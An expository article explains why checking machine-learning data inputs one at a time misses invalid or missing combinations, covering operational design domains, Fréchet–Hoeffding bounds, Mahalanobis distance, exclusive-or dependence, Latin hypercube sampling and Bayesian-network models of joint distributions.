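# Multivariate representativeness of machine-learning data, and why checking inputs one at a time misses invalid combinations

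## What representative data and invalid combinations are

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs that an algorithm has fitted to examples, rather than one that engineers wrote. The model is dependable, at best, for inputs like those examples, and a good test score is evidence only about inputs like the test cases. Anyone who wants to put such a model in an aircraft or a car therefore has to show that the training and test data match the conditions in which it will operate, a property engineers call representativeness.

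The usual way to show that data are representative is to check each input separately, for example by comparing the altitudes in the data with those expected in service, then doing the same for speed and weather. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) takes this approach. It does not show whether the values occur together in the right combinations.

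### Temperature and precipitation

For example, a driver-assistance camera's performance can depend on the air temperature and the type of precipitation. The table gives invented figures for one town, as shares of its wet-weather hours.

| | Below 0 °C | 0 to 10 °C | Above 10 °C | Any temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Rain | 1% | 14% | 55% | 70% |
| Either | 21% | 24% | 55% | 100% |

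The bottom row is the marginal distribution of temperature, which shows how often each temperature band occurs regardless of precipitation type. The right-hand column is the marginal distribution of precipitation type. The six cells in the middle form the joint distribution, which shows how often each combination occurs. If temperature did not affect precipitation type, every cell would be the product of its row and column totals, and snow above 10 °C would make up 0.30 × 0.55, or 16.5%, of the hours, but it never occurs in the table. Relationships like this, which the joint distribution contains and the marginal distributions do not, are called dependence.

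The support of a distribution is the region where it has nonzero probability, which here is five of the six cells. A check that considers temperature and precipitation type separately, and accepts every value of each that occurs, will accept all six cells, including the one with zero probability.

In *Spatial variation of the rain–snow temperature threshold across the Northern Hemisphere*, Jennings, Winchell and colleagues (2018) analyzed 17.8 million observations from 29 years. They found that rain and snow are equally frequent at 1.0 °C on average, though this threshold ranges from −0.4 to 2.4 °C for 95% of weather stations. It also varies with humidity, from 0.7 °C in nearly saturated air to 4.5 °C when relative humidity is between 40% and 50%, because evaporation cools a falling snow crystal and keeps it frozen. Whether snow at 4 °C is rare or ordinary therefore depends on humidity, which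 the table does not include.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD in two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude. The ontology describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. In the paper's notation, the taxonomy is a space *X* of parameter values, each constraint is a subset *R*ᵢ of *X*, and a condition belongs to the ODD only if it lies in every *R*ᵢ. Checking ranges one at a time tests only whether a condition lies in *X* and ignores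 the constraints. Some ranges are fairly evident, but the constraints can be almost impossible to define beforehand, for example when they involve the weather.

An ODD defined in this way specifies a region of conditions, but not how often they occur. Judging whether data are representative also requires a target distribution to compare them against. This target may come from the ODD or from the world outside it, and the two may differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) follows ISO 34503 in separating the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions a vehicle may encounter. In practice, the target operational domain is often broader than the ODD. The paper compares data and target over joint categories such as rainy–urban–night. Even five factors with two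 values each give 32 such categories.

### Four kinds of combination

Suppose the camera's designers accept temperatures from −20 to 40 °C and both rain and snow, but rule out rain below freezing because it ices the lens. Snow at 25 °C is physically impossible. Rain at −3 °C is possible, and according to Jennings and colleagues it is common in parts of the United States influenced by the Gulf of Mexico, but the ODD excludes it. Snow at 4 °C in damp air is possible and allowed, but rare. If the team collected all its data in a very cold January and a hot July, the data would lack snow at 1 °C, even though it is common in operation.

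An invalid combination is a set of values that are each allowed alone but cannot occur together, or are excluded together from the operational design domain (ODD). Examples are snow at 25 °C and rain at −3 °C. A missing combination can occur in operation but is absent from the data.

These cases are easy to confuse because they can look identical in a data set, where each may appear as an empty or nearly empty cell. Determining why the cell is empty requires knowledge from outside the data. In the weather records of Jennings and colleagues, for example, observations in the most humid band outnumber those in the three driest bands by 12.7 to 1, and observations at high air pressure outnumber all others by more than 8.6 to 1. The first imbalance comes from the weather, since precipitation is more likely in humid air. The second comes from the placement of the weather stations, which are mostly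 at low elevations, where pressure is high. Nobody could identify these causes from the counts alone.

The harm depends on where the combination turns up, or fails to.

| Combination | Training data | Test data | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | The model fits responses to states that never occur | The score moves for reasons irrelevant to service | A sensor has probably failed, and the model returns an answer anyway |
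| Excluded from the ODD | The model fits cases outside its intended function | The score mixes in performance that nobody promised | The input arrives sooner or later, and a range check lets it through |
| Rare | A few examples have little pull on the fit | There are too few cases to estimate an error rate | The model has to cope, and an over-strict monitor rejects a valid input |
| Missing from the data | The model has to extrapolate from other conditions | The score holds no evidence about the condition | Failures come without warning |

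The worst situation is probably a combination missing from both the training and the test data because a single collection campaign supplied both. The test score then does not show that the model was never trained on that combination.

### Categories of data around an ODD

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) classifies data by their position relative to the operational design domain (ODD). Its example is the take-off part of a flight envelope, with airspeed between Mach 0 and Mach 0.4 and altitude between −1,300 and 15,000 feet. Nominal data lie in the interior of the ODD and are correct. An edge case lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme value. A corner case lies where extreme values of two or more parameters meet, and may be feasible or infeasible. Mach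 0 at 15,000 feet passes the range check for each parameter but is infeasible, because the aeroplane would have to be standing on a runway at that altitude and no such runway exists. Outliers are all data outside the ODD, including infeasible corner cases.

An inlier is a bad record that looks like a good one. If a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, a point at Mach 0.35 moves from outside the envelope to the middle of it. A novelty is a point inside the ODD as described that would fall outside it if the description included one more parameter. In the paper's example, a model receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet but gives the correct response for Mach 0.225, because the ODD description omits air temperature. Omitting humidity could cause the same problem for the camera.

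Kaakai and colleagues want training data free of outliers, inliers and novelties. During operation, they want the system around the model to detect outliers and keep them from reaching it. Novelties are harder to handle, because a system that could recognise them at run time would already have the missing parameter among its inputs. Even with valid data, the model may underperform in localised regions on nominal inputs it did not see in training, and it may malfunction on unseen edge and corner cases.

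However, the scheme has a gap, because designers may list every relevant parameter and still forget a constraint between two of them. Snow at 25 °C then lies inside the ODD as written, well away from any corner. It is neither an outlier under the written ODD nor a novelty, since no parameter is missing. It need not come from a processing error either, because a simulator that draws each input separately will produce it regularly.

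### Two meanings of "representative"

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed how researchers use the word "representative" and found two senses in particular that can conflict. In the first, which they call reflection, the sample has the same proportions as the population. In the second, coverage, the sample contains at least one observation from each relevant part of the population, in any proportion. Aviation guidance calls for both, under the names representativeness and completeness.

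A random sample can roughly match the population's proportions and still miss rare combinations. If a combination occurs in one hour out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 hours misses it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 90%, and a sample of 10,000 hours still misses it 37% of the time. Collecting such hours on purpose fills the gap but distorts the proportions. If 100 of the 10,000 hours in the data contain the combination, it is 100 times as frequent there as in the population.

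Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard showed the conflict on US census data. They drew samples of 31,306 from 156,532 Californian records. Proportional samples kept age, sex and race groups in their true proportions, while coverage samples were more likely to include people whose records had few near neighbours. The proportional samples were very close to the population in hours worked (a distance of 0.07, against 3.7 for the coverage samples) but less diverse by race (an entropy of 1.18, against 1.82). Models fitted to the proportional samples predicted Californian incomes better, with a mean squared error of 0.792 against 0.832, but models fitted to the coverage samples did better in 41 of the 50 other places (the remaining states and Puerto Rico).

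This is good evidence that the two aims conflict, but much weaker evidence about combinations, because the distances and the entropy describe single features. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that matching each attribute's average or extremes does not show that its distribution matches, and that joint distributions complicate matters further.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an industrial and academic working group, states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The group could not agree on whether the requirement to be representative should apply to the training data or only to the test data.

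### What a statistical test can tell

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could have come from a stated distribution. A two-sample test checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution, which doesn't have to be stated. Engineers use a goodness-of-fit test when they have a written target, and a two-sample test when they have only samples, such as a test set and a batch of recordings from service.

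Suppose 30% of wet hours are snowy in the target and 31% are in the data. The chi-squared test, a common goodness-of-fit test, sorts the data into bins and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected across them. With 1,000 records, this gives (310 − 300)²/300 + (690 − 700)²/700, or about 0.48. The p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least this large if the data came from the target. Here it is 0.49, which gives no reason to suspect a mismatch. With 100,000 records and the same 31%, the statistic is 48 and the p-value is about five in a trillion.

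A high p-value does not show that the data fit, because the sample may be too small for the test to detect a difference. The probability that a test detects a difference that exists is called its power, and it grows with the sample size and the size of the difference. Even when the p-value is very small, the difference may not matter. Judging whether it does requires an effect size, a measure that does not grow merely because the sample does. One such measure is Cramér's V, which in this setting is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the product of the number of records and one less than the number of bins. It is 0.02 for both samples above. Stefani and colleagues found the chi-squared test unsuitable for their large data sets and instead used Cramér's V and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

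Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. In the weather table, if a data set has the right share of each temperature band and the right share of snow but pairs the two at random, its distance from the true distribution is 0 for temperature, 0 for precipitation type, and 0.33 for the combinations.

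It is safe to check inputs separately if they are independent of each other, both in operation and in the process that produced the data. But independence is a claim about the joint distribution, and someone has to establish it. If the inputs depend on each other, the evidence has to show how much damage an error in that dependence does, and whether a joint test would have enough statistical power to detect it with the amount of data a project can collect.

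## The mathematical argument against separate checks

Checking inputs one at a time uses only their marginal distributions, so two data sets with the same marginals get the same result even if they combine input values differently. How much this matters depends on how different two such data sets can be, which takes only arithmetic to work out.

### Two climates with the same marginals

Suppose a town is cold half the time and warm the other half, and snowy half the time and dry the other half. Both of these invented climates fit that description.

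| | Climate A, snow | Climate A, dry | Climate B, snow | Climate B, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Warm | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose that in two climates, half of all hours are cold and half have snow. In climate A it snows only when it is cold, so warm hours with snow and cold hours without snow never occur. In climate B it snows regardless of temperature, so each of these combinations makes up a quarter of all hours. If A is the target and the data come from B, half the records are combinations that never occur in the target, but every separate check passes because the marginals are identical.

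Once the marginals are known, one number determines all four cells of the table. Let *t* be the share of hours that are both cold and snowy. Cold hours make up 50% of the total, so the cold and dry share is 50% − *t*. Snowy hours also make up 50%, so the warm and snowy share is 50% − *t* too, which leaves *t* for warm and dry. No share can be negative, so *t* can be anything from 0 to 50%. Climate A has *t* = 50%, climate B has *t* = 25%, and a climate with *t* = 0 would have snow only in warm hours.

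### The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

The same reasoning works for any two events. If one has probability *p*, the other has probability *q*, and both happen together with probability *t*, the remaining three cells are *p* − *t*, *q* − *t* and 1 − *p* − *q* + *t*. None of them can be negative, so

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ *t* ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and every value of *t* between them gives a valid joint distribution. Suh, Bonifay and Cai (2025), in *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach*, describe the set of all two-by-two tables as a tetrahedron whose corners are the tables with all the probability in one cell. Fixing one marginal restricts the tables to a plane through the tetrahedron. Fixing both restricts them to the line segment where the two planes cross. The ends of this segment are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds,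 and only one point on it represents independence.

The upper bound is zero only if *p* or *q* is zero. So if two values each occur somewhere in the data, their marginals cannot show that they never occur together. This is the central objection to separate checks, since a check should rule out invalid combinations. In the weather table, where 30% of hours have snow and 55% are above 10 °C, the bounds on warm snow are 0 and 30%, so the marginals are consistent with anything from no snow above 10 °C to all of it falling there.

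The lower bound is more useful because it can prove that a combination occurs. If 80% of hours are cold and 70% are snowy, at least 50% are both.

This guarantee weakens as inputs are added. For *d* events with probabilities *u*₁ to *u*_d, *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives bounds equivalent to

max(0, *u*₁ + … + *u*_d − (*d* − 1)) ≤ probability of all together ≤ the smallest *u*.

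The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one event fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Suppose each input stays in its normal range 90% of the time. Two inputs are then both in range at least 80% of the time, and five inputs are all in range at least 50% of the time. For ten inputs, the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is 90% in every case.

### How many numbers the marginals leave open

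Dividing each of *d* inputs into *k* bins gives *k*ᵈ combinations of bins. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others and *k*ᵈ − 1 are free. Each marginal distribution has *k* − 1 free probabilities for the same reason, so the marginals together have *d*(*k* − 1). With five inputs and ten bins per input, the joint distribution has 99,999 free probabilities, compared with 45 for the marginals together.

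Checking pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs supplies more numbers. If the row and column totals of a two-input table are known, the last entry in each row and column can be calculated from the others, so each pair adds (*k* − 1)² new numbers. *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization* (2019) states this result for tables of any size. A group of *r* inputs adds (*k* − 1)ʳ numbers beyond those from its smaller groups. The count for five inputs with ten bins each is as follows.

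| Distributions known | New numbers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | 45 | 45 |
| Every pair | 810 | 855 |
| Every group of three | 7,290 | 8,145 |
| Every group of four | 32,805 | 40,950 |
| All five together | 59,049 | 99,999 |

More than half of the numbers remain open even when someone knows the joint distribution of every four inputs.

Psychologists face the same growth when they analyse tests. A test of 20 questions marked right or wrong has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible answer patterns, but only 20 averages and 190 pairs of questions. Suh and colleagues generate artificial test data from the averages and pairs alone, because sampling evenly from the space of full tables is feasible only for a small number of questions.

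The count shows how many joint probabilities the marginals leave undetermined, not how much risk this creates. Physical laws relate many of these probabilities to each other, so a few parameters may be enough to describe a joint distribution over five inputs well. But this simplification requires knowing how the inputs depend on each other, which the marginals can't show.

### A valid region much smaller than its ranges

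Range checks have a similar problem that doesn't involve probabilities. The points that pass a range check on every input form a box, but constraints between the inputs can make the valid region a small part of that box.

Suppose five devices share one electrical supply, and each input is the power one device draws, as a fraction of the supply's capacity. Each device can draw anything from 0 to 1, but their total cannot exceed 1. A device can draw the full capacity when the other four are off, so each input still spans its full range, and narrowing any range would reject valid conditions.

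The valid share of the box is easiest to find by switching from the five draws to their running totals, which are the first device's draw, the sum of the first two, and so on up to the sum of all five. This switch preserves volume. Valid sets of draws correspond one-to-one with rising sequences of five totals between 0 and 1. Five numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are equally likely to come in any of 5! = 120 orders, and only one of these is rising. The valid region is therefore 1/120 of the box, or 0.83%.

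For *d* inputs, the share is 1/*d*!, which is a half for two inputs, a sixth for three, and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

This is a share of volume, so it applies directly to a simulator that draws each input evenly across its range. More than 99% of that simulator's five-device records would be invalid. But the distribution of each input would probably be wrong too, so checking those distributions separately could reveal the problem.

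A better simulator is more worrying. Suppose every valid condition is equally likely. Small draws are then much more common than large ones, because a large draw leaves little for the other devices, and each device's draw *x* has the density 5(1 − *x*)⁴. A simulator that draws each device's power separately from this density has perfect marginals, yet about 28% of its records exceed the capacity of the supply. (With two devices the figure is exactly one in six.)

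### Mahalanobis distance

Two inputs are often strongly correlated without any hard constraint between them. For example, suppose the readings of two altimeters on the same aircraft, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ* = 0.95.

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are then equally unusual when each input is checked separately, since every coordinate is two standard deviations from its mean. A check that accepts any value within three standard deviations of the mean accepts both points. But at (2, 2) both altimeters read high, which should happen occasionally, while at (2, −2) one reads high and the other low, so their readings are inconsistent.

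To measure the difference, look at the sum and the difference of the two readings. The variance of *x* + *y* is 2(1 + *ρ*), or 3.9, and the variance of *x* − *y* is 2(1 − *ρ*), or 0.1. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so it makes sense to square each one, divide it by its own variance and add the results:

*D*² = (*x* + *y*)² / 2(1 + *ρ*) + (*x* − *y*)² / 2(1 − *ρ*).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. At (2, 2) the difference is zero, so *D*² = 16/3.9, about 4.1. At (2, −2) the sum is zero, so *D*² = 16/0.1 = 160. If the inputs were uncorrelated, *D*² would be *x*² + *y*², which is 8 at both points.

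For two normal inputs, the probability of a point farther out than *D* is exp(−*D*²/2). About 13% of readings are farther out than (2, 2), but the probability of a reading farther out than (2, −2) is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so a faulty altimeter is a far better explanation than chance.

With more inputs, the same distance is *D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**), where **μ** holds the means and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. The inverse matrix replaces the divisions by 3.9 and 0.1 above. Experiments are needed to determine how well such distances catch individual invalid inputs in practice, but the distances are limited by definition because they use no information about dependence beyond the covariances of pairs.

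### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose two inputs record whether an aircraft's left and right generators are running, and a third records whether a warning light is on. The light comes on when exactly one generator is running, a relationship called exclusive-or. For simplicity, assume each generator runs half the time, independently of the other.

| Left generator | Right generator | Light | Share of hours |
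|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 25% |
| Off | Running | On | 25% |
| Running | Off | On | 25% |
| Running | Running | Off | 25% |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations of values occurs 25% of the time. Every pair of inputs is therefore independent, so the left generator's state alone doesn't help predict whether the light is on. But only four of the eight possible triples occur. The combination of both generators running with the light on is invalid, and no check of single inputs or pairs can detect it.

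Mahalanobis distance can't distinguish valid triples from invalid ones either. With the inputs coded as 0 and 1, each has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and all the covariances are zero, so the squared distance from the mean is 3 for all eight triples.

Fontana and Semeraro (2025), in *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions*, describe every joint distribution of three binary inputs with equal means. These distributions form a solid shape with flat faces, and each one is a weighted mixture of the distributions at the corners. Each corner distribution includes at most four of the eight possible combinations of values. When each input is 1 half the time, there are six corners. Four of them include only two combinations each, so a data set can have balanced inputs and still lack six of the eight combinations. The other two are the exclusive-or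 table above and its mirror image, in which the light comes on when the generators agree.

Mixing the exclusive-or table with its mirror image, in any proportion, changes neither the marginals nor the pairwise distributions. An equal mixture makes all three inputs fully independent. The joint distribution of three binary inputs has seven free parameters. The marginals fix three and the pairwise distributions fix three more, which leaves only the mixing proportion free.

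Checking inputs three at a time, or in any larger groups short of the full set, can still miss invalid combinations. For example, a dataset might have any number of independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, plus one more that is yes only when an odd number of the others are yes. If any one input is left out, the rest are independent, yet half of the possible combinations of all the inputs never occur.

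Exclusive-or is an extreme case, and most real dependence probably shows up at least partly in pairs. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) gives a milder example, in which someone draws three items without replacement from six, two of each of three kinds. Each draw on its own is equally likely to be any kind, but the joint distribution differs from that of three independent draws by 0.248 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs account for 0.189 bits. The remaining 0.059 bits, about a quarter of the total, appear only when all three draws are considered together.

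### What a failed check proves

Separate checks are still useful, because if a marginal is wrong, the joint distribution must be wrong too. Each marginal probability is a sum of joint probabilities, so identical joint distributions have identical marginals.

The total variation distance between two joint distributions is at least as large as the distance between any pair of corresponding marginals, because any event that concerns one variable alone is also an event in the joint distribution. If 30% of target hours are snowy and 45% of the hours in the data are, the joint distance is at least 0.15, regardless of how snow and temperature are related.

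Cook gives an exact version of this for the case where the inputs are independent in the target distribution:

divergence of the data from the target = sum of the marginal divergences + total correlation.

Total correlation is the divergence of the data's joint distribution from the product of its own marginals, and it is zero when the inputs are independent in the data. Neither total correlation nor the error from mismatched marginals can be negative, so one cannot offset the other. When the marginals match, the whole error is total correlation, which separate checks do not measure.

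Cook's formula assumes a target with independent inputs, which is the easiest case but not the usual one. Suppose the target is climate A and the data come from climate B. Both marginal divergences are zero, and the total correlation is also zero because snow and temperature are independent in B. Yet the true divergence is infinite, because the data contain warm snow, which has zero probability in A. So a team cannot use the formula's sum to judge its data when the inputs depend on each other in operation.

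### When the marginals fix an average

There is also a kind of question that marginals answer completely. Suppose the camera from the weather example has a lens heater that draws 40 watts when it is cold and a wiper that draws 20 watts when it snows. Average power is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 watts in both climate A and climate B. In general, if a quantity is a sum of functions that each depend on one input,

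*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*_d) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d),

then its average is the sum of the separate averages, and each of those depends on one marginal alone. Such a function is called additive.

For inputs that take finitely many values, additive functions are also the only ones whose average the marginals always fix. To see why, start from a joint distribution in which every combination occurs. Take a little probability from cold snow and from warm dry weather, and give equal amounts to cold dry weather and warm snow. No marginal changes. The average of *f* changes in proportion to

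*f*(cold, dry) + *f*(warm, snow) − *f*(cold, snow) − *f*(warm, dry),

which is zero only if the effect of snow is the same in cold and warm weather. If the average never changes under any such swap, *f* must be additive.

A model's error rate is also an average, so we can use this to tell when matched marginals are enough for a test score. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians in warm, dry weather, cold adds 2 percentage points and snow adds 4. The average is then 4% in both climates. Suppose instead that the camera misses 1% in all conditions except warm snow, where it misses 21% because wet flakes stick to the lens. The average is then 1% in climate A and 6% in climate B. A team that tested in A and deployed in B would have matched both marginals and underestimated the miss rate by a factor of six.

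When a function isn't additive, the marginals may still limit its average. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) describes how the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give upper and lower limits on such averages over all joint distributions with the same marginals. For the camera with the wet-snow problem, the average lies between 1% and 11%, depending on how much of the snow falls in warm weather.

### Latin hypercube sampling

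Whether a function is additive matters in computer experiments, where engineers choose which inputs to run through a slow simulation. A popular method, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and places one run in each interval. This covers each input, taken alone, about as evenly as possible.

Data can cover the range of each input evenly and still cover the combinations of inputs poorly. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) gives an example with five runs and three inputs. Each input's range is divided into five intervals, with one run in each. But when two of the inputs are plotted against each other, the runs lie roughly along a diagonal and leave much of the space unexplored. The levels of these two inputs have a correlation of −0.7, although nobody intended them to be dependent.

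Lin and Tang also give a theorem by the statistician Michael Stein that shows how much even coverage of each input is worth. With *n* independent random runs, the variance of the estimated average is Var(*f*)/*n*. With a Latin hypercube it is approximately

(1/*n*) × [Var(*f*) − the sum of the variances of the main effects],

where an input's main effect is the average of *f* at each value of that input, minus the overall average. For *x*₁ + *x*₂ the main effects account for all the variance, so the leading error term disappears. For (*x*₁ − ½)(*x*₂ − ½), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, each main effect is zero and the method gains nothing to leading order. *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling* (2015) describes this as filtering out the additive part of a function, and reduces the remaining error by stratifying groups of inputs together.

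Lin and Tang call covering a whole high-dimensional space with few runs "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking" and turn to designs that cover small groups of inputs well. One such design uses nine runs for four inputs with three levels each, and every pair of inputs takes each of its nine combinations of levels exactly once. But the four inputs together have 81 combinations, and at least 72 get no run. The design is a sensible compromise if pairs matter most, but if combinations of three or more inputs matter more, it fails for the same reason as a check of pairs.

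### Averages, medians and rare failures

Even for an additive quantity, the marginals determine only the average. The heater and wiper together draw 60 watts in half of all hours in climate A and a quarter of all hours in climate B. The marginals are enough to calculate average consumption when choosing a battery, but choosing a fuse requires knowing whether the heater and wiper run at the same time.

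The frequency of rare failures is especially sensitive to correlation between inputs. For example, the sum of two standard normal inputs exceeds 3 about 1.7% of the time when they are independent and 6.4% of the time when their correlation is 0.95. The average of the sum is zero in both cases.

Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*, looked for the dependence between inputs that gives the worst result when engineers know only the marginals. In one example, the result was the median of a sum of two inputs with very heavy tails. For two of the kinds of dependence they tried, the worst case lay between independence and perfect dependence, at a rank correlation of about 0.53, so checking only those two extremes would have missed it.

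Benoumechiara and colleagues also studied a real industrial component whose safety depends on the ratio of its resistance to the stress on it during an accident. A simulation computed this ratio from six uncertain inputs. Engineers had measured most of the inputs in separate experiments, so they knew the dependence within only two of the 15 pairs of inputs. The researchers calculated the 1% quantile, the value that the ratio falls below in 1% of simulated accidents, and compared it with a critical limit of 1. The quantile was about 1.8 when they treated the 13 unknown pairs as independent, and about 1.1 under the worst dependence they found with the same marginals.

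This shows how much assuming independence for convenience can make a result look too favorable. The true dependence was unknown, so the component may not be that close to the limit. Values below 1.1 may also be possible, because the search covered only one family of dependence (Gaussian copulas, which carry over the correlation pattern of normal inputs) and stayed within limits that experts considered realistic.

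### When separate checks are adequate

Separate checks are adequate for rejecting data, since a genuine mismatch in one marginal is enough. They are adequate for accepting data if the inputs are independent, or if the only purpose is to estimate the average of an additive quantity. The second case requires evidence that the effect of each input does not depend on the others, which is a strong claim to make about a machine-learning model's error rate.

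Range checks are exact when the operational design domain (ODD) is a box, with no constraints between its parameters and no physically impossible combinations inside it. Every point that passes is then valid, but the data may still be unrepresentative or incomplete.

Separate checks can also be enough when a worst-case bound meets the requirement. If each of five inputs is outside its range in at most 0.1% of hours, then all five are in range in at least 99.5% of hours, regardless of how the inputs depend on each other. This is enough for an engineer who needs 99%, but showing 99.9% also requires knowing whether the inputs tend to leave their ranges at the same time.

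## Fitting a joint distribution to data

When separate checks are not enough, engineers need a model of the joint distribution, either to judge a data set against or to generate simulated test cases. They rarely know this distribution, so they estimate it from a limited number of records. Every estimation method relies on an assumption to assign probabilities to combinations that nobody recorded. If the assumption is wrong, the fitted model can give an invalid combination a substantial probability.

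### Tables of counts

The simplest method is to divide each input into bins and count how often each combination occurs. These invented counts cover 200 wet hours in the town from the first weather table.

| | Below 0 °C | 0 to 10 °C | Above 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Rain | 0 | 30 | 110 |

Snow above 10 °C has a count of zero because it never occurs in this town, which makes it a structural zero. Rain below freezing makes up 1% of wet hours, but a sample of 200 wet hours has a 13% chance of containing none. Its zero count is due to chance and is called a sampling zero.

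If the team uses the raw proportions as probabilities, both combinations get a probability of zero. A single record of freezing rain in a later data set would then make that data set's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count. If the team adds 1 to each of the six cells, freezing rain gets 1/206, or about 0.5%, which is closer to the truth than zero. But warm snow also gets about 0.5%, so a simulator that draws from the smoothed table produces about five impossible records per thousand.

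The solution is to leave structural zeros out of the smoothing, which requires someone to list them. (If the target is the camera's operational design domain rather than the town, the list also includes rain below freezing, because the designers excluded it.)

A full table makes no assumption about how the inputs depend on each other, but with five inputs of ten bins each, it has 100,000 cells. If a team has 10,000 records and smooths the table by adding 1 to each cell, about 91% of the estimated probability comes from the smoothing rather than the data.

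### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network needs fewer numbers because it assumes that most inputs depend directly on only a few others. It is a graph with one node per input and an arrow to each input from every input it depends on directly, called its "parents". Each input has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying the relevant entry from each table gives the joint probability.

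Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a network for automated driving with five factors that each take two values. Weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic depends on time of day. Highways make up 60% of driving, and 65% of driving happens in the daytime. Traffic is heavy 35% of the time during the day and 50% of the time at night.

| | Highway | Urban road |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse weather | 25% | 37.5% |
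| Speed of 50 km/h or less | 30% | 65% |

The probability of slow driving in heavy traffic on an urban road at night in adverse weather is therefore 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.375 × 0.50 × 0.65, or 1.7%. If the factors were independent with the same marginals, it would be 0.7%.

This network needs eight probabilities, whereas an unrestricted table of the 32 combinations needs 31. With ten bins per input, a network in which one input has no parent and the other four have one parent each needs 9 + 4 × 90 = 369 probabilities, compared with 99,999 for an unrestricted table.

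The network needs fewer probabilities because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption. In the driving network, weather is connected to speed only through road type. This implausibly implies that drivers on a given road go just as fast in adverse weather as in clear weather. Adding an arrow from weather to speed would fix this but require two more probabilities.

A network can represent an impossible combination exactly, as a zero in one of its tables, but only if that table includes all the inputs involved. For example, if both generators are parents of the warning light, the light's table contains only zeros and ones and reproduces the exclusive-or rule. However, a procedure that looks for arrows by testing pairs of inputs would find none, because every pair is independent.

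*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a related approach in which experts draw a graph of the factors and their dependencies, and the analyst fits the model to samples. The analyst estimates the marginal distributions with standard statistics, then sets a noise parameter, β, for each dependence so that the model's covariance matches that of the samples. This makes the model easy to inspect, but it assumes that the dependence is linear, so two factors with a strong curved relationship and zero covariance would look unrelated.

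### Interval estimates for scenario suites

A scenario suite is a collection of driving situations for testing an automated vehicle. Its distribution is easy to find by counting the scenarios, but the distribution of real driving conditions is uncertain because operational records are limited. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore estimate the real distribution as a range, using a Bayesian method that combines records with a prior belief.

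The prior has two parts. Its mean *y* is the expected share of each category, which in their example comes from the driving network. Its strength *n*₀ is the number of records that the belief is worth. If *k* of *n* records fall in a category, the updated estimate of its share is

(*n*₀*y* + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

Adding 1 to each of six cells is the special case where *n*₀ is 6 and every *y* is 1/6. Setting *y* to zero for an impossible category keeps its estimate at zero unless a record falls in it.

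Nobody knows the right strength, so the researchers use a range from 5 to 20. For example, suppose experts expect a category to make up 5% of driving, but it appears in none of 40 records. The estimate is 0.6% with a strength of 5 and 1.7% with a strength of 20. This range of estimates reflects only uncertainty about the strength. Finding no occurrences in 40 records is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share as high as 7%.

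In the published example, the researchers generated a suite of 1,600 scenarios from the network, making difficult conditions more common. They gave adverse weather 1.4 times its normal weight, urban roads 1.3, night 1.25, heavy traffic 1.2 and low speed 1.15. They then measured the total variation distance between the suite and the estimated real distribution.

| Prior strength | Distance |
|---|---|
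| 5 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 0.0045 |

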